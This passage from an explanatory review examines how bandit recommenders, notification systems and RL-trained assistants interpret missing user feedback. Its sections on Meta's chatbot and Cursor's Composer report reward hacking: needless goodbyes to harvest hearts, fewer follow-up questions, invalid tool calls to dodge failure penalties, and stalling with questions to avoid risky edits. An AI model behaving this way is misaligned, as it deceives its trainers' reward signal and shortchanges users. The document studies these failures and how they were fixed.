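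Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, address this problem at the gaming platform Roblox, which uses Thompson sampling to choose the thumbnail image for each game. Updates there arrive hours late. Their method lets the company set the probability ε that a new thumbnail's draw will beat the current winner's. The new item's prior is

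Beta(nrq, nr(1 − q))

where n is the number of times the system has shown the incumbent, r sets the strength of the prior, and q is its mean. The company chooses ε and r, and the method works out q. It adds the same prior to the incumbent's record so that the comparison is fair, approximates both distributions with normal curves, and solves the resulting quadratic equation for q.

For the video service, B has n = 10,000 and a like rate of 1%. With r = 0.1 and ε = 10%, the equation gives a q of about 0.62%. The service therefore treats A as if it already had 1,000 showings and about six likes, so twenty showings without feedback lower A's chance of being chosen only from 10% to about 9%. The strong prior also slows A's rise, so A, with a true like rate of 2%, needs about 330 showings to catch up with B.

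### What the Roblox tests found

Zhao and colleagues first simulated ten batches of 10,000 choices each. Five items had success rates of 5% to 9%, and at the fifth batch they added a sixth with a rate of 1%. The best version of the new method produced 8,798 successes, 9.5% more than the 8,034 with the uniform prior.

Nearly all of this difference can come from a single batch. A uniform draw exceeds the incumbent's 9% success rate about 91% of the time, so the weak item would get about 9,100 showings before the first update. Each showing is 8 percentage points less likely to succeed than one of the incumbent, so the batch would lose about 730 successes, close to the actual difference of 763.

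The researchers deliberately made the new item weak to test how well each method limits waste. A system that never showed it could expect about 8,800 successes, so the simulation favors caution and can't measure how many successes caution would lose when a new item is good. Forcing the system to show the new item 3% of the time for one batch did almost as well, with 8,762 successes and an overlapping margin of error. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a fixed but realistic prior such as Beta(1, 100).

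They then ran a 20-day experiment on Roblox, assigning whole games to different versions. They counted a showing as a success if the user played the game for longer than a set time, and as a failure otherwise. Regretted impressions are showings of thumbnails other than the eventual winner.

| Version | Play-through rate | Regretted impressions | New thumbnails that became the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
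| Existing system | Baseline | 64.1% | Not reported |
| New prior, ε = 3% | +0.20% | 52.1% | 71.65% |
| New prior, ε = 10% | +0.19% | 50.6% | 71.73% |

Both increases in the play-through rate were statistically significant, and the 10% version had 21% fewer regretted impressions than the existing system. But whenever a developer added a thumbnail, the existing system gave it a uniform prior and also deleted the records of all the game's other thumbnails, restarting them from Beta(1, 1). Some or most of the improvement may have come from keeping those records.

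The last column shows why the prior shouldn't be treated as a forecast of quality. The 3% version started each new thumbnail with a 3% chance of beating the incumbent, yet about 72% of them won. The system corrected its low starting estimate because it kept showing new thumbnails often enough. Without a figure for the existing system, the experiment can't show whether the cautious start caused Roblox to miss any good thumbnails. The company adopted the 10% version, partly because it found winners faster in complex cases and partly because developers could hardly see a 3% share on their traffic charts and thought their new images weren't getting a fair trial.

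### Can better predictions replace exploration?

Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that more accurate predictions for new items reduce the need for explicit exploration and its short-term cost. Pinterest's system for choosing which new images to test is an example. It began with Thompson sampling and later changed to a model that predicts each image's engagement rate from its content and from data outside Pinterest. The system combines the prediction a with the observed responses:

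(aN + positive responses) / (N + showings)

where N is the number of showings that the prediction is worth. If the model predicted a 2% like rate for A and N were 100, A's estimate after 20 silent showings would be 2/120, or 1.67%. It would take 100 silent showings to bring A down to B's level, so even a greedy rule would give A a fair trial. But if the model predicted 0.5%, A would start below B and the greedy rule would never show it. Good predictions help the items they are right about, and exploration is still necessary to find the ones they underrate. Pinterest kept its exploration bonuses in the later ranking stage, where they produced further gains.

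A test at Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics platform, supports using both. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that shows people other readers' comments to interest them in a new series. The system uses Thompson sampling and counts every showing without a click as a failure. A language model, GPT-4.1, estimated how often people would click on each comment, and the system gave this estimate the weight of 40 showings. One group had estimates adjusted for the reader's gender, another had estimates adjusted for how well the comment conveyed what was distinctive about the series, and a third had the uniform prior. Each group had about 595,000 users.

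| Earlier showings of the comment | Clicks with the gender version | Clicks with the content version |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 10–49 | +9.5% | +7.8% |
| 50–199 | +6.7% | Not reported |
| 200 or more | +3.1% | −4.2% |

If predictions could replace exploration, the gains should have been largest for comments with no record. Lee and colleagues conclude that the priors speed up early learning once some feedback arrives, but note that the first row has wide margins of error. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the priors influenced which comments reached ten showings. Across all showings, the gender version had no clear effect on clicks and the content version reduced them by 5.7%. Both versions also concentrated showings on fewer comments, which leaves less data on the others.

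The prompt gave the model an expected click rate of 10% to 30% for typical comments. The actual average was about 1.8%, so the model's estimates were much too high, but they could still help rank the better comments first.

Another approach is to explore only when the greedy rule appears to be failing. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) proposed this in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* with medical treatment in mind, where giving a patient anything but the apparently best option may be unethical. Their algorithm, Greedy-First, starts with the greedy rule and repeatedly tests whether each arm is getting data from a wide enough variety of people. If an arm isn't, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method. They prove that when people differ enough from one another, it will probably never switch. For the video service, such a test would at least draw attention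 to A's 20 showings, and somebody could decide whether to show A again or drop it.

### What exploration can't correct

All of these methods protect A from bad luck, but not from a low response rate. Item C, whose creator asks for likes, satisfies fewer viewers than A (40% compared with 50%) but has twice the like rate (4% compared with 2%). A service that counts silence as failure will rank C above A, and more exploration reinforces this mistake. Suppose the service uses Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, and both videos have earned likes at their true rates. Its chance of choosing A next is about 13% after 200 showings of each video and about 0.5% after 1,000 showings of each.

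The service is doing well on likes, but it loses one satisfied viewer for every ten showings of C, for as long as it runs. Exploration fixes data starvation by showing A often enough to measure its like rate accurately, but the like rate is the wrong measure.

Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, study a related problem, in which the system knows that a response is missing and doesn't record it as a zero. When responses go missing purely by chance, an ordinary UCB algorithm can ignore the gaps and only learns more slowly, but otherwise ignoring them can make regret grow in proportion to time.

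For example, suppose half of a video's viewers watch to the end, and 80% of them are satisfied, compared with 20% of the rest. The video then satisfies 50% of its viewers overall. If 10% of those who finish answer a survey and only 2% of the others do, 70% of the answers will be positive. The service would then prefer this video to one that satisfies 60% of its viewers and gets representative answers. Mahrooghi and colleagues propose correcting for groups that seldom answer, as the survey weighting described earlier does. Their method averages the answers within each group and weights the groups by their share of all viewers. This gives the correct 50% if satisfied and dissatisfied people within a group are equally likely to answer. In simulations with ten arms and 100,000 rounds, an ordinary UCB algorithm's regret grew almost linearly, while the corrected algorithm's was much lower.

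They also cover the harder case in which people's satisfaction itself affects whether they answer. The service then needs further information, such as viewing time, that is related to satisfaction but doesn't separately affect who answers. The guarantee on regret weakens as the response rate of the least responsive group falls, and it disappears if that rate is zero. With only a "like" button, dissatisfied viewers in the example never respond, so the service can't use this method until at least some of them can report their dissatisfaction.

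## What do notification systems and proactive assistants learn when nobody answers?

A notification system decides whether to contact a person as well as what to send. If it counts each unopened message as a failure and stops contacting people who seem unresponsive, it gets no data on whether they would have opened a different message, or the same one at another time. When one viewer ignores a video, a recommender can still use other viewers' responses to estimate its appeal, but other people's responses don't show when this particular person would like to hear from an app.

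Suppose a news app starts with an estimate that each new user will open 5% of its messages, and weights that estimate as if it were based on 20 messages. It contacts a user only while their estimated open rate is at least 3%. After 14 unopened messages, the estimate falls to 1/34, or 2.9%, and the app stops. A user who would open 5% of messages has a 49% chance of leaving the first 14 unopened. If the first 14 messages are all sent in the evening, a user who would open 20% of morning messages but only 1% of evening ones has an 87% chance of opening none of them, and the app would then stop without having sent a morning message.

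It may still be right to stop sending messages. Ignoring a message is the easiest way to decline it, and someone who has ignored 14 may not want another. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?* that people who receive irrelevant messages may learn to ignore them, turn notifications off or delete the app. Sending too many messages can therefore cut off data as well, since a system can't learn how someone responds to messages they have blocked.

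### When does silence reduce contact?

In their work on Twitter's notifications, O'Brien and colleagues scored an opened message as 1 and an unopened one as 0. An unsent message also scored 0, because nobody could open it. With these scores, a system that considers only the current message should always send it, since even a 1% chance of an open is better than none. Counting silence as zero reduces contact only if designers add something else, such as a minimum open rate, a penalty for each message or a model of future harm.

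Twitter's existing system used a minimum predicted open rate and a daily limit. The researchers replaced the minimum with a model based on how many messages in a row a person had opened or ignored. People who had ignored a streak of messages were less likely than usual to open the next one. This doesn't prove that the ignored messages put them off, because someone who opens messages only at weekends would show the same pattern every week.

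The records couldn't settle the matter, because Twitter's earlier rules had left nothing to chance and the logs didn't include unsent messages. The researchers therefore tried several values for κ, the share of the pattern that they assumed was causal. If a person's open rate was half its usual level after several ignored messages and κ was 0.2, the model treated the messages as having reduced it by only 10%. The system then sent a message if its chance of being opened was at least

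γ(V₀ − V₋) / [1 + γ(V₊ − V₋)]

Here V₀ is the model's expected number of future opens if it sends nothing now, V₊ is the number after an opened message, and V₋ is the number after an ignored one. The discount factor γ gives distant opens less weight. If, after discounting, an ignored message would reduce future opens by 0.05 and an opened one would increase them by 0.20, the minimum chance of an open is 0.05/1.25, or 4%.

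In this model, sending nothing leaves the streak unchanged. A person who has ignored ten messages has the same streak after a month without messages, and hears from Twitter again only if a message scores above their minimum.

The researchers tested the system for 33 days. These are some of the results, compared with the existing system:

| Version | Messages sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
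|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| κ = 0.2, daily limit raised by two | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| κ = 0.4, usual daily limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| κ = 0.6, daily limit raised by one | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

The open rate can be a misleading measure of success, because a system can raise it just by contacting unresponsive people less. With κ at 0.4, the open rate rose by 14.5%, but people opened about as many messages in total as before, and fewer of them used Twitter each day. Of the versions in the table, only the one with κ at 0.2 sent fewer messages than the existing system while raising both the open rate and the number of daily users.

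*Is now a good time?*, a conference poster by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues on the same work, adds a version tuned to focus on the types of user for whom the model worked well. This version sent 18% more messages than the existing system and increased daily active users by 2.3%, so sending less isn't always better. According to the poster, the model seemed to do badly for the two least active types of user, possibly because it had less data on them. That would fit data starvation, but the paper identifies two other types as the weak ones. The researchers planned to make some decisions at random and record unsent messages, which would help them distinguish cause from coincidence.

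### Which reminder works best?

The language-learning app Duolingo used to choose its daily practice reminders at random from a prewritten pool. It replaced random selection with a bandit algorithm, described in Yancey and Settles's *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020). The company analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days, and Duolingo Research has released data that record whether each learner responded within two hours. The reward is a lesson completed within that time, so a learner who practises three hours later counts as not having responded.

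Many learners, especially those who have practised every day for months, would do a lesson whichever reminder they received. Duolingo explains that this gave reminders written for such learners an unfair advantage, so it compares each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. For example, if 60% of learners do a lesson after one reminder, and 60% of similar learners do one after other reminders, the first reminder adds nothing. A reminder that gets 11% of learners to practise when others get 10% is better. People who never respond have little effect on this comparison, because they lower both rates by the same proportion.

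Reminders also lose their effect when people see them too often. The bandit lowers a reminder's score after a learner sees it, then lets the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary. It therefore switches to other reminders after each use, whereas a greedy rule would keep choosing the same one. Yancey and Settles report that the bandit increased daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. But it chooses only which reminder to send, so it can't detect when a learner who doesn't respond would do better with none.

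### Comparing a message with no message

To learn whether contact helps, a system has to estimate what people would do without it. Suppose an app's heavy users visit on 60% of days when they get a message and 59% of days when they don't, while light users visit on 8% and 5%. The message adds three percentage points among light users and only one among heavy users. A system that ranked people by how often they visited after a message would still send the most messages to heavy users, whose visits depend on them least. Meta (2022) describes using this kind of causal estimate on Instagram to find very active users who would see the content anyway. It sent fewer notifications while improving people's experience.

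*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a week of data from 2% of LinkedIn users, for whom the system sometimes chose at random whether to send a push notification, show a less intrusive badge on the app's icon, or do nothing. The new model was rewarded for predicted clicks and actual visits, and penalized for sending too much. A visit counts even if the person didn't click on anything, so an unopened notification isn't necessarily a failure. In a one-week test, visits rose by 0.72% and notifications fell by 1.68%, with no clear change in the click rate.

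In *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reward the video app Douyin's notification system when a person becomes active and penalise it when someone turns notifications off, which is a clearer sign of disapproval than silence. A message followed by neither scores zero. The system increased the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28% and reduced the rate at which they turned notifications off by 1.9%. It also chooses when to next consider contacting each person. Long gaps would leave it with less data on quiet users, but certain events, such as a favourite creator starting a live broadcast, prompt it to reconsider sooner.

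### Do quiet people want better messages or fewer?

Some dormant users do respond to better notifications. *UniPinRec* (2026) reports that after Pinterest changed the model that chooses the content of its notifications, dormant users opened 1.72% more push notifications, about twice the increase among all users. For those who responded, the choice of message had been part of the problem. But the gain is small, about 17 more opens for every 1,000 before, and we can infer little from it about the people who still opened none.

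Other evidence favours sending fewer notifications, but the benefits may be slow to appear. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent one group of people only a few notifications for a year. Their use of the app recovered gradually, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more. A test as short as LinkedIn's one week or Twitter's 33 days could have made the same policy look like a failure.

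Health apps can often measure the behaviour they are trying to change without a reply. HeartSteps, which encourages people to walk, decided at random up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion, and counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Oralytics, which encourages people to brush their teeth, decided before each of two daily brushing times whether to send a message, and a sensor in the toothbrush recorded the brushing. Someone who ignored every message but brushed well still gave the system useful data.

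Oralytics kept the chance of sending a message between 20% and 80%, whatever it had learned about a person. It therefore kept messaging participants who didn't respond, and it always had some occasions without a message for comparison. It also subtracted a penalty from the reward when somebody had received many messages recently. Sensor data can still be ambiguous, since a lack of recorded steps can mean that a person sat still or left the tracker at home.

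### Assistants that offer help unasked

An AI assistant that can offer help unasked may have to decide several times a minute whether to speak. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, tested a tutor that watched people's handwritten calculus through a phone camera. For one group of 40 learners, the tutor could step in unasked. It analysed their work 5,047 times and waited after 96% of these analyses. Eight of the 40 received no unrequested messages.

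This restraint came from a fixed policy, not from learning from people's silence. The tutor waited unless it detected an important error or the learner stayed stuck on the same step for some time. A pause alone didn't prompt it to step in. Of the 167 unrequested messages it sent, 157 concerned errors. Learners who received these messages mostly disagreed that they were interruptions, with an average rating of 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

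Of the 32 learners in this group who had received unrequested messages, 11 said they wanted the tutor to step in more, compared with one of the eight who hadn't received any. The numbers are small, and those eight may have made fewer mistakes, but people may also be less likely to want a kind of help they haven't experienced. If the tutor had taken a lack of requests as a lack of interest, it would have left alone five learners who received its corrections but never wrote to it. Wanting more help isn't evidence of learning more from it, however, and test scores didn't differ detectably between this group and two others whose tutors responded only when asked.

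Kotalwar and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that interruptions can also be unwelcome. Programmers who had paused to think sometimes found it disruptive when an assistant treated their inactivity as a cue to speak. In another study, people preferred a proactive assistant only if its interruptions were limited and spaced out.

### What exactly did the person refuse?

Help can be unwelcome because it comes at the wrong time, does too little or does too much. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these reasons by asking 20 expert annotators to judge 8,000 responses from ten AI models in 400 everyday scenarios. The models could do nothing, draw attention to something, prepare an action or carry it out. The annotators rejected 3,575 responses and judged 61% of those to be too early or excessive.

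Annotators rejected some help even when it was well timed. The reminders they rejected tended to do too little, while the completed actions tended to go too far. For example, an assistant might have good reason to remind someone to buy supplies before a trip, but no permission to buy them itself. If it bought them and recorded the person's objection only as a "no" to help with travel, it might also stop sending the reminders they wanted.

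The results also support some restraint. Annotators accepted about 74% of decisions to do nothing and 53% of decisions to step in, averaged over the ten models. The models chose when to hold back, so this doesn't mean that doing nothing would have been right more often in every scenario. People an assistant actually interrupts might also react differently from the annotators.

Asking permission gives an assistant a clearer answer than sending a notification does. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, describes an agent that reads the notifications on a person's phone and suggests what to do about them. If an airline cancels a flight, the agent looks for alternatives, checks the person's calendar and proposes a plan for them to confirm. The service adapts to people's responses over time. It would benefit from recording ignored proposals separately from rejected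 ones, because a rejection is good evidence against the plan, while an unanswered proposal may have arrived during a meeting.

An assistant can also make fewer mistakes with a new user by starting with better guesses. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on simulated people with different preferences about timing, independence and style, then let it adapt to each real user's feedback. In a study, the 34 participants preferred its responses more often than those of versions without this training, and their trust and satisfaction grew over several sessions.

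AI companions, which people use as friends or romantic partners, may instead treat silence as a reason to make contact. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Both kinds can activate on a timer and message a person who hasn't written, but the companions' stated reason is more often the relationship itself. Some systems enforce a person's refusal of further contact in code, while others only include it in the language model's instructions and let the model decide whether to write again.

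## How do language models trained on users' reactions treat silence?

A language model can change what it writes to get better scores, whereas a video recommender can only choose among existing videos. If training counts silence as negative feedback, the model shifts towards messages that people react to. If training doesn't penalize silence, the model may learn to avoid giving people anything to judge. Companies have run into both problems in widely used products.

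These companies mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a response, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat responses that received high rewards. Because few people react to any particular message, a developer may train a second model, called a reward model, to predict reactions and use its predictions as rewards.

### One heart in a thousand messages

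*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta treated silence as negative feedback with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users could press and hold a message to add a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labelled a message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. If half of all messages satisfied their readers, a missing heart would lower the chance that a given message had done so from 50% to only 49.95%.

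A model trained on the raw data could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts in their million training examples to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a message with a 0.1% real chance of a heart should score about 10%, and one with a 0.2% chance about 18%. These scores are much too high to read as probabilities, but they still rank messages in the same order.

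The reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. It also predicted how new versions of the chatbot would do. Across ten earlier versions, none of which Meta had directly trained to earn hearts, the correlation between the model's average score and the change in hearts when real users tried each version was 0.95.

This is good evidence that the model predicts hearts, but weaker evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. People who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds, a modest effect for such a large difference. People who like chatbots may also be more likely to press hearts and to come back, without either causing the other.

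### When does a missing heart still rank answers correctly?

As with likes on videos, counting silence as a "no" still ranks answers correctly if satisfied people press the heart at similar rates for every answer. Suppose one answer satisfies 60% of people and another satisfies 40%. The first gets more hearts unless people satisfied by the second are at least 1.5 times as likely to press the heart, perhaps because its tone is warmer.

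Refusals break this condition because people are unlikely to send a heart when a chatbot rightly declines to help with something harmful, even if they accept the decision. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals for this reason. Using a safety classifier to remove such cases from the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate reward for safety.

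A perfect estimate of satisfaction wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone who wanted help writing a threatening letter may be dissatisfied with a refusal. A "no" would then describe their opinion correctly, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot should have refused.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can learn to rank answers without seeing two answers to the same question. They took a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers, randomly kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This suggests that a reward model can learn from separate conversations. But every 0 in the test came from a person who had rejected the answer,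 so the test doesn't show how well this works when most of the zeros come from users who gave no feedback.

### Goodbyes earn hearts

Meta then trained three versions of its chatbot, with different weights on the heart model's score, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results with tests of helpfulness and safety that the researchers ran separately:

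| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 28% gain is much more certain than the 9.7% gain, which has a margin of error running from roughly 1% to 19%. That range is calculated as if every prompt were independent, even though one person can send many.

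The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In the most heavily trained version, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person whose messages were unclear. Han and colleagues explain that people tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If that stayed true, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28% increase in hearts, and most of the increase would have other causes, such as the change in tone.

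Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A question in the middle of a conversation seldom gets a heart, however useful it is, because the person is busy answering it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on a later Meta system, reports the same problem with thumbs-up buttons. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. The reward model also picked up differences in the balance of positive and negative labels between uses of the chatbot, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model can use these differences to predict the label from the type of conversation, without judging the answer.

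Meta's researchers concluded that these reward models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, but kept their scores as one of several used to choose among answers the chatbot had already written. This gives the chatbot less opportunity to exploit the scores, though a cheerful goodbye can still be chosen if it is among the candidates.

### Why Cursor penalises suggestions that nobody accepts

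A missing response is more informative when responding is easy. In the code editor Cursor, a model called Tab predicts a programmer's next edit each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The suggestion appears where the programmer is working and can be accepted with a single key. The model runs more than 400 million times a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company began training Tab on these reactions in 2025. In their simplified version, the rewards are:

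- 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts
- −0.25 for a suggestion that they don't accept
- 0 if the model suggests nothing

If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only if p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward makes only those suggestions and otherwise shows nothing. Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for one that isn't accepted would set the threshold at t instead. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions.

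The −0.25 penalty makes sense even if silence reveals little about the quality of the code, because it can be understood as a penalty for interrupting the programmer. An unwanted suggestion interrupts them whether it is wrong, badly timed or not what they had in mind. The same reasoning doesn't justify a heart model's zeros, because a useful message doesn't become a nuisance when nobody adds a heart to it.

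The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers would have got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, 100 suggestions would have become 79, with about 25 accepted in both cases and the number not accepted falling from 75 to 54.

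GitHub reports a similar trade-off in the Copilot feature that suggests edits. In a randomised test, a November release showed suggestions 24.5% less often, and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. If that rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept, they accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. The feature's reinforcement learning relied on another model's grades instead of users' reactions. Some programmers had complained of too many suggestions, but others wanted more.

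### What does the model learn about suggestions it withholds?

Tab gets a reward of 0 whenever it withholds a suggestion, whether or not the programmer would have welcomed it. The total reward therefore can't show whether the model withholds too many suggestions. The model can learn this only by making suggestions in similar situations.

Tab does some of this automatically because its training method requires the model to vary its behaviour. Suppose the model makes a suggestion with probability s in a certain kind of situation. In a simple version of the method, the average correction to the model's tendency to suggest is proportional to

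s(1 − s)(p − 0.25)

If programmers would accept 40% of these suggestions, the last factor is positive and training pushes s upwards. But the factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model suggests half the time and only about 0.01 when it suggests 1% of the time. Training therefore corrects the model about 25 times more slowly at the lower rate. This is a milder form of data starvation, in which the model still gets evidence, but only a little.

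At Cursor's scale, common situations would still produce plenty of data. A situation that makes up one request in a million, perhaps one involving an unusual programming language, would come up about 400 times a day and produce four suggestions a day if s were 1%. The model may also learn about it from other languages. Cursor could measure what the model misses by showing a small random sample of the suggestions it would normally withhold and counting how many of them programmers accept.

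The method also needs fresh data, because the calculation assumes that the reactions are to the current model. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the reactions for the next step. Old records from a version that made more suggestions would contain some of the missing reactions, but the company couldn't add them to the training data without correcting for the difference between the versions.

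Another approach is to learn from what programmers write. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Tencent. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished there, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces as the right answer. Another language model shortens this to the part that would have made a useful suggestion. The system gets an answer whether the programmer accepted its suggestion, ignored it or never saw one.

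Sometimes the programmer adds nothing, so the correct answer is an empty one. Dong and colleagues found that too many training examples of this kind made the model tend to suggest nothing. They found that the best mixture for 50,000 examples had one empty answer for every ten others, and that larger datasets needed an even smaller share of empty answers.

Over five months, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code written by AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the system wasn't raising its acceptance rate just by making only its safest suggestions. These figures compare successive versions, so other changes may have contributed. The code a programmer leaves in a file is also not always the best answer, since it may be a quick fix or a mediocre suggestion they accepted to save time.

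GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally designed Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the characters that programmers accept remain in their code.

### Ten seconds without an answer

Developers have to decide when an unanswered suggestion counts as rejected. The team behind RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, made this rule explicit when it reproduced Cursor's approach with an open-source programming assistant. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the assistant reports "accepted" if the programmer presses Tab and "not accepted" if they edit something else or let ten seconds pass.

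Ten seconds is enough time to finish a line but may be too short to read a long function. If people take longer to read longer suggestions, the rule would count more of the good long ones as failures, and training would favour short ones. The rule would also record a rejection when a programmer reads the suggestion and then types the same code by hand.

The experiment doesn't test any of this. The team didn't have enough real users, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training on about 3,000 Python examples raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, compared with 6.5 for a model about 20 times its size. Since DeepSeek provided both the training rewards and the test scores, some of the gain may reflect its particular preferences. The result shows that the training software works, but not how well ten seconds of silence measures a programmer's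 opinion.

### When a missing outcome costs nothing

Cursor had the opposite problem with Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer by issuing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

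Suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1, and discarding an example has the same effect as a reward of 0. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, attempting the task has an expected reward of

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken tool call is therefore the better choice. Training can make it more likely without rewarding it directly, because each failure makes a real attempt less likely and leaves more probability for everything else the model might do, including breaking the call.

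With these rewards, Composer would avoid any task with less than a 50% chance of success. The same calculation gives Tab its 25% threshold. Holding back is useful for Tab, since a suggestion the user is unlikely to accept is mostly a distraction, but someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug wants it to try. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken tool calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so any attempt with some chance of success would be better.

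Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward depended partly on the edits it made and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Cursor couldn't penalise every question, because some requests are unclear. One solution would be to judge a question by the work that follows it. If asking raised the chance of success from 60% to 90%, the expected reward from the edit would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which would outweigh a small penalty for taking up the person's time. If asking raised the chance only from 90% to 92%, the expected reward would rise from 0.8 to 0.84, and a penalty of 0.1 would make asking a mistake. Cursor hasn't said exactly how it changed the reward.

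Training changed how often Meta's chatbot and Composer asked questions, regardless of whether people needed them. The chatbot asked fewer because questions seldom received hearts, while Composer asked more because asking helped it avoid a bad score.

Training on real users has still improved Composer. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In a randomised comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.3% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. These gains are modest, but both measures reflect what programmers want more closely than a heart reaction does.

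Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice in training on simulated programming tasks. Some researchers exclude attempts that run past the maximum length, since the model did not finish them. The report cites one study in which excluding them made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding them in small tests and kept them. It also penalises some poor uses of tools, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Separately, it tests whether the model edits code when somebody has only asked a question.

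Feedback will probably become rarer as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect people to return to longer tasks only every few hours. A person who reviews the finished work can give clearer feedback, but that one response has to cover hundreds of actions that nobody commented on.

### Is any default neutral?

Training assigns a default reward to cases with no recorded outcome. If a model can influence whether people respond, it gets more reward by avoiding a response whenever the expected reward for getting one is below that default. Any default therefore creates an incentive, because a high one encourages the model to avoid being judged and a low one encourages it to seek reactions.

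The incentive would disappear if d always equalled the true value of the silent case, but that value is unknown. Silence meant a mistake from one dog trainer and success from another, and chatbot users may differ just as much. Setting d to the true average of the silent cases isn't enough either, because training changes which cases are silent. Composer's broken tool calls may at first have been accidents, about as common on easy tasks as on hard ones, in which case discarding them would have done little harm. Once Composer had learned to make broken calls on hard tasks, the discarded cases were mostly tasks it would have failed.

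A developer can instead train a model only on clear responses. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with a very small language model that worked as a shopping assistant for simulated customers. Each day it attempted 30 purchases, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge relied on the customer's stated verdict and drew no lesson from silence. Over two weeks, five runs of this version each collected between zero and seven lessons, and none of the lessons were wrong.

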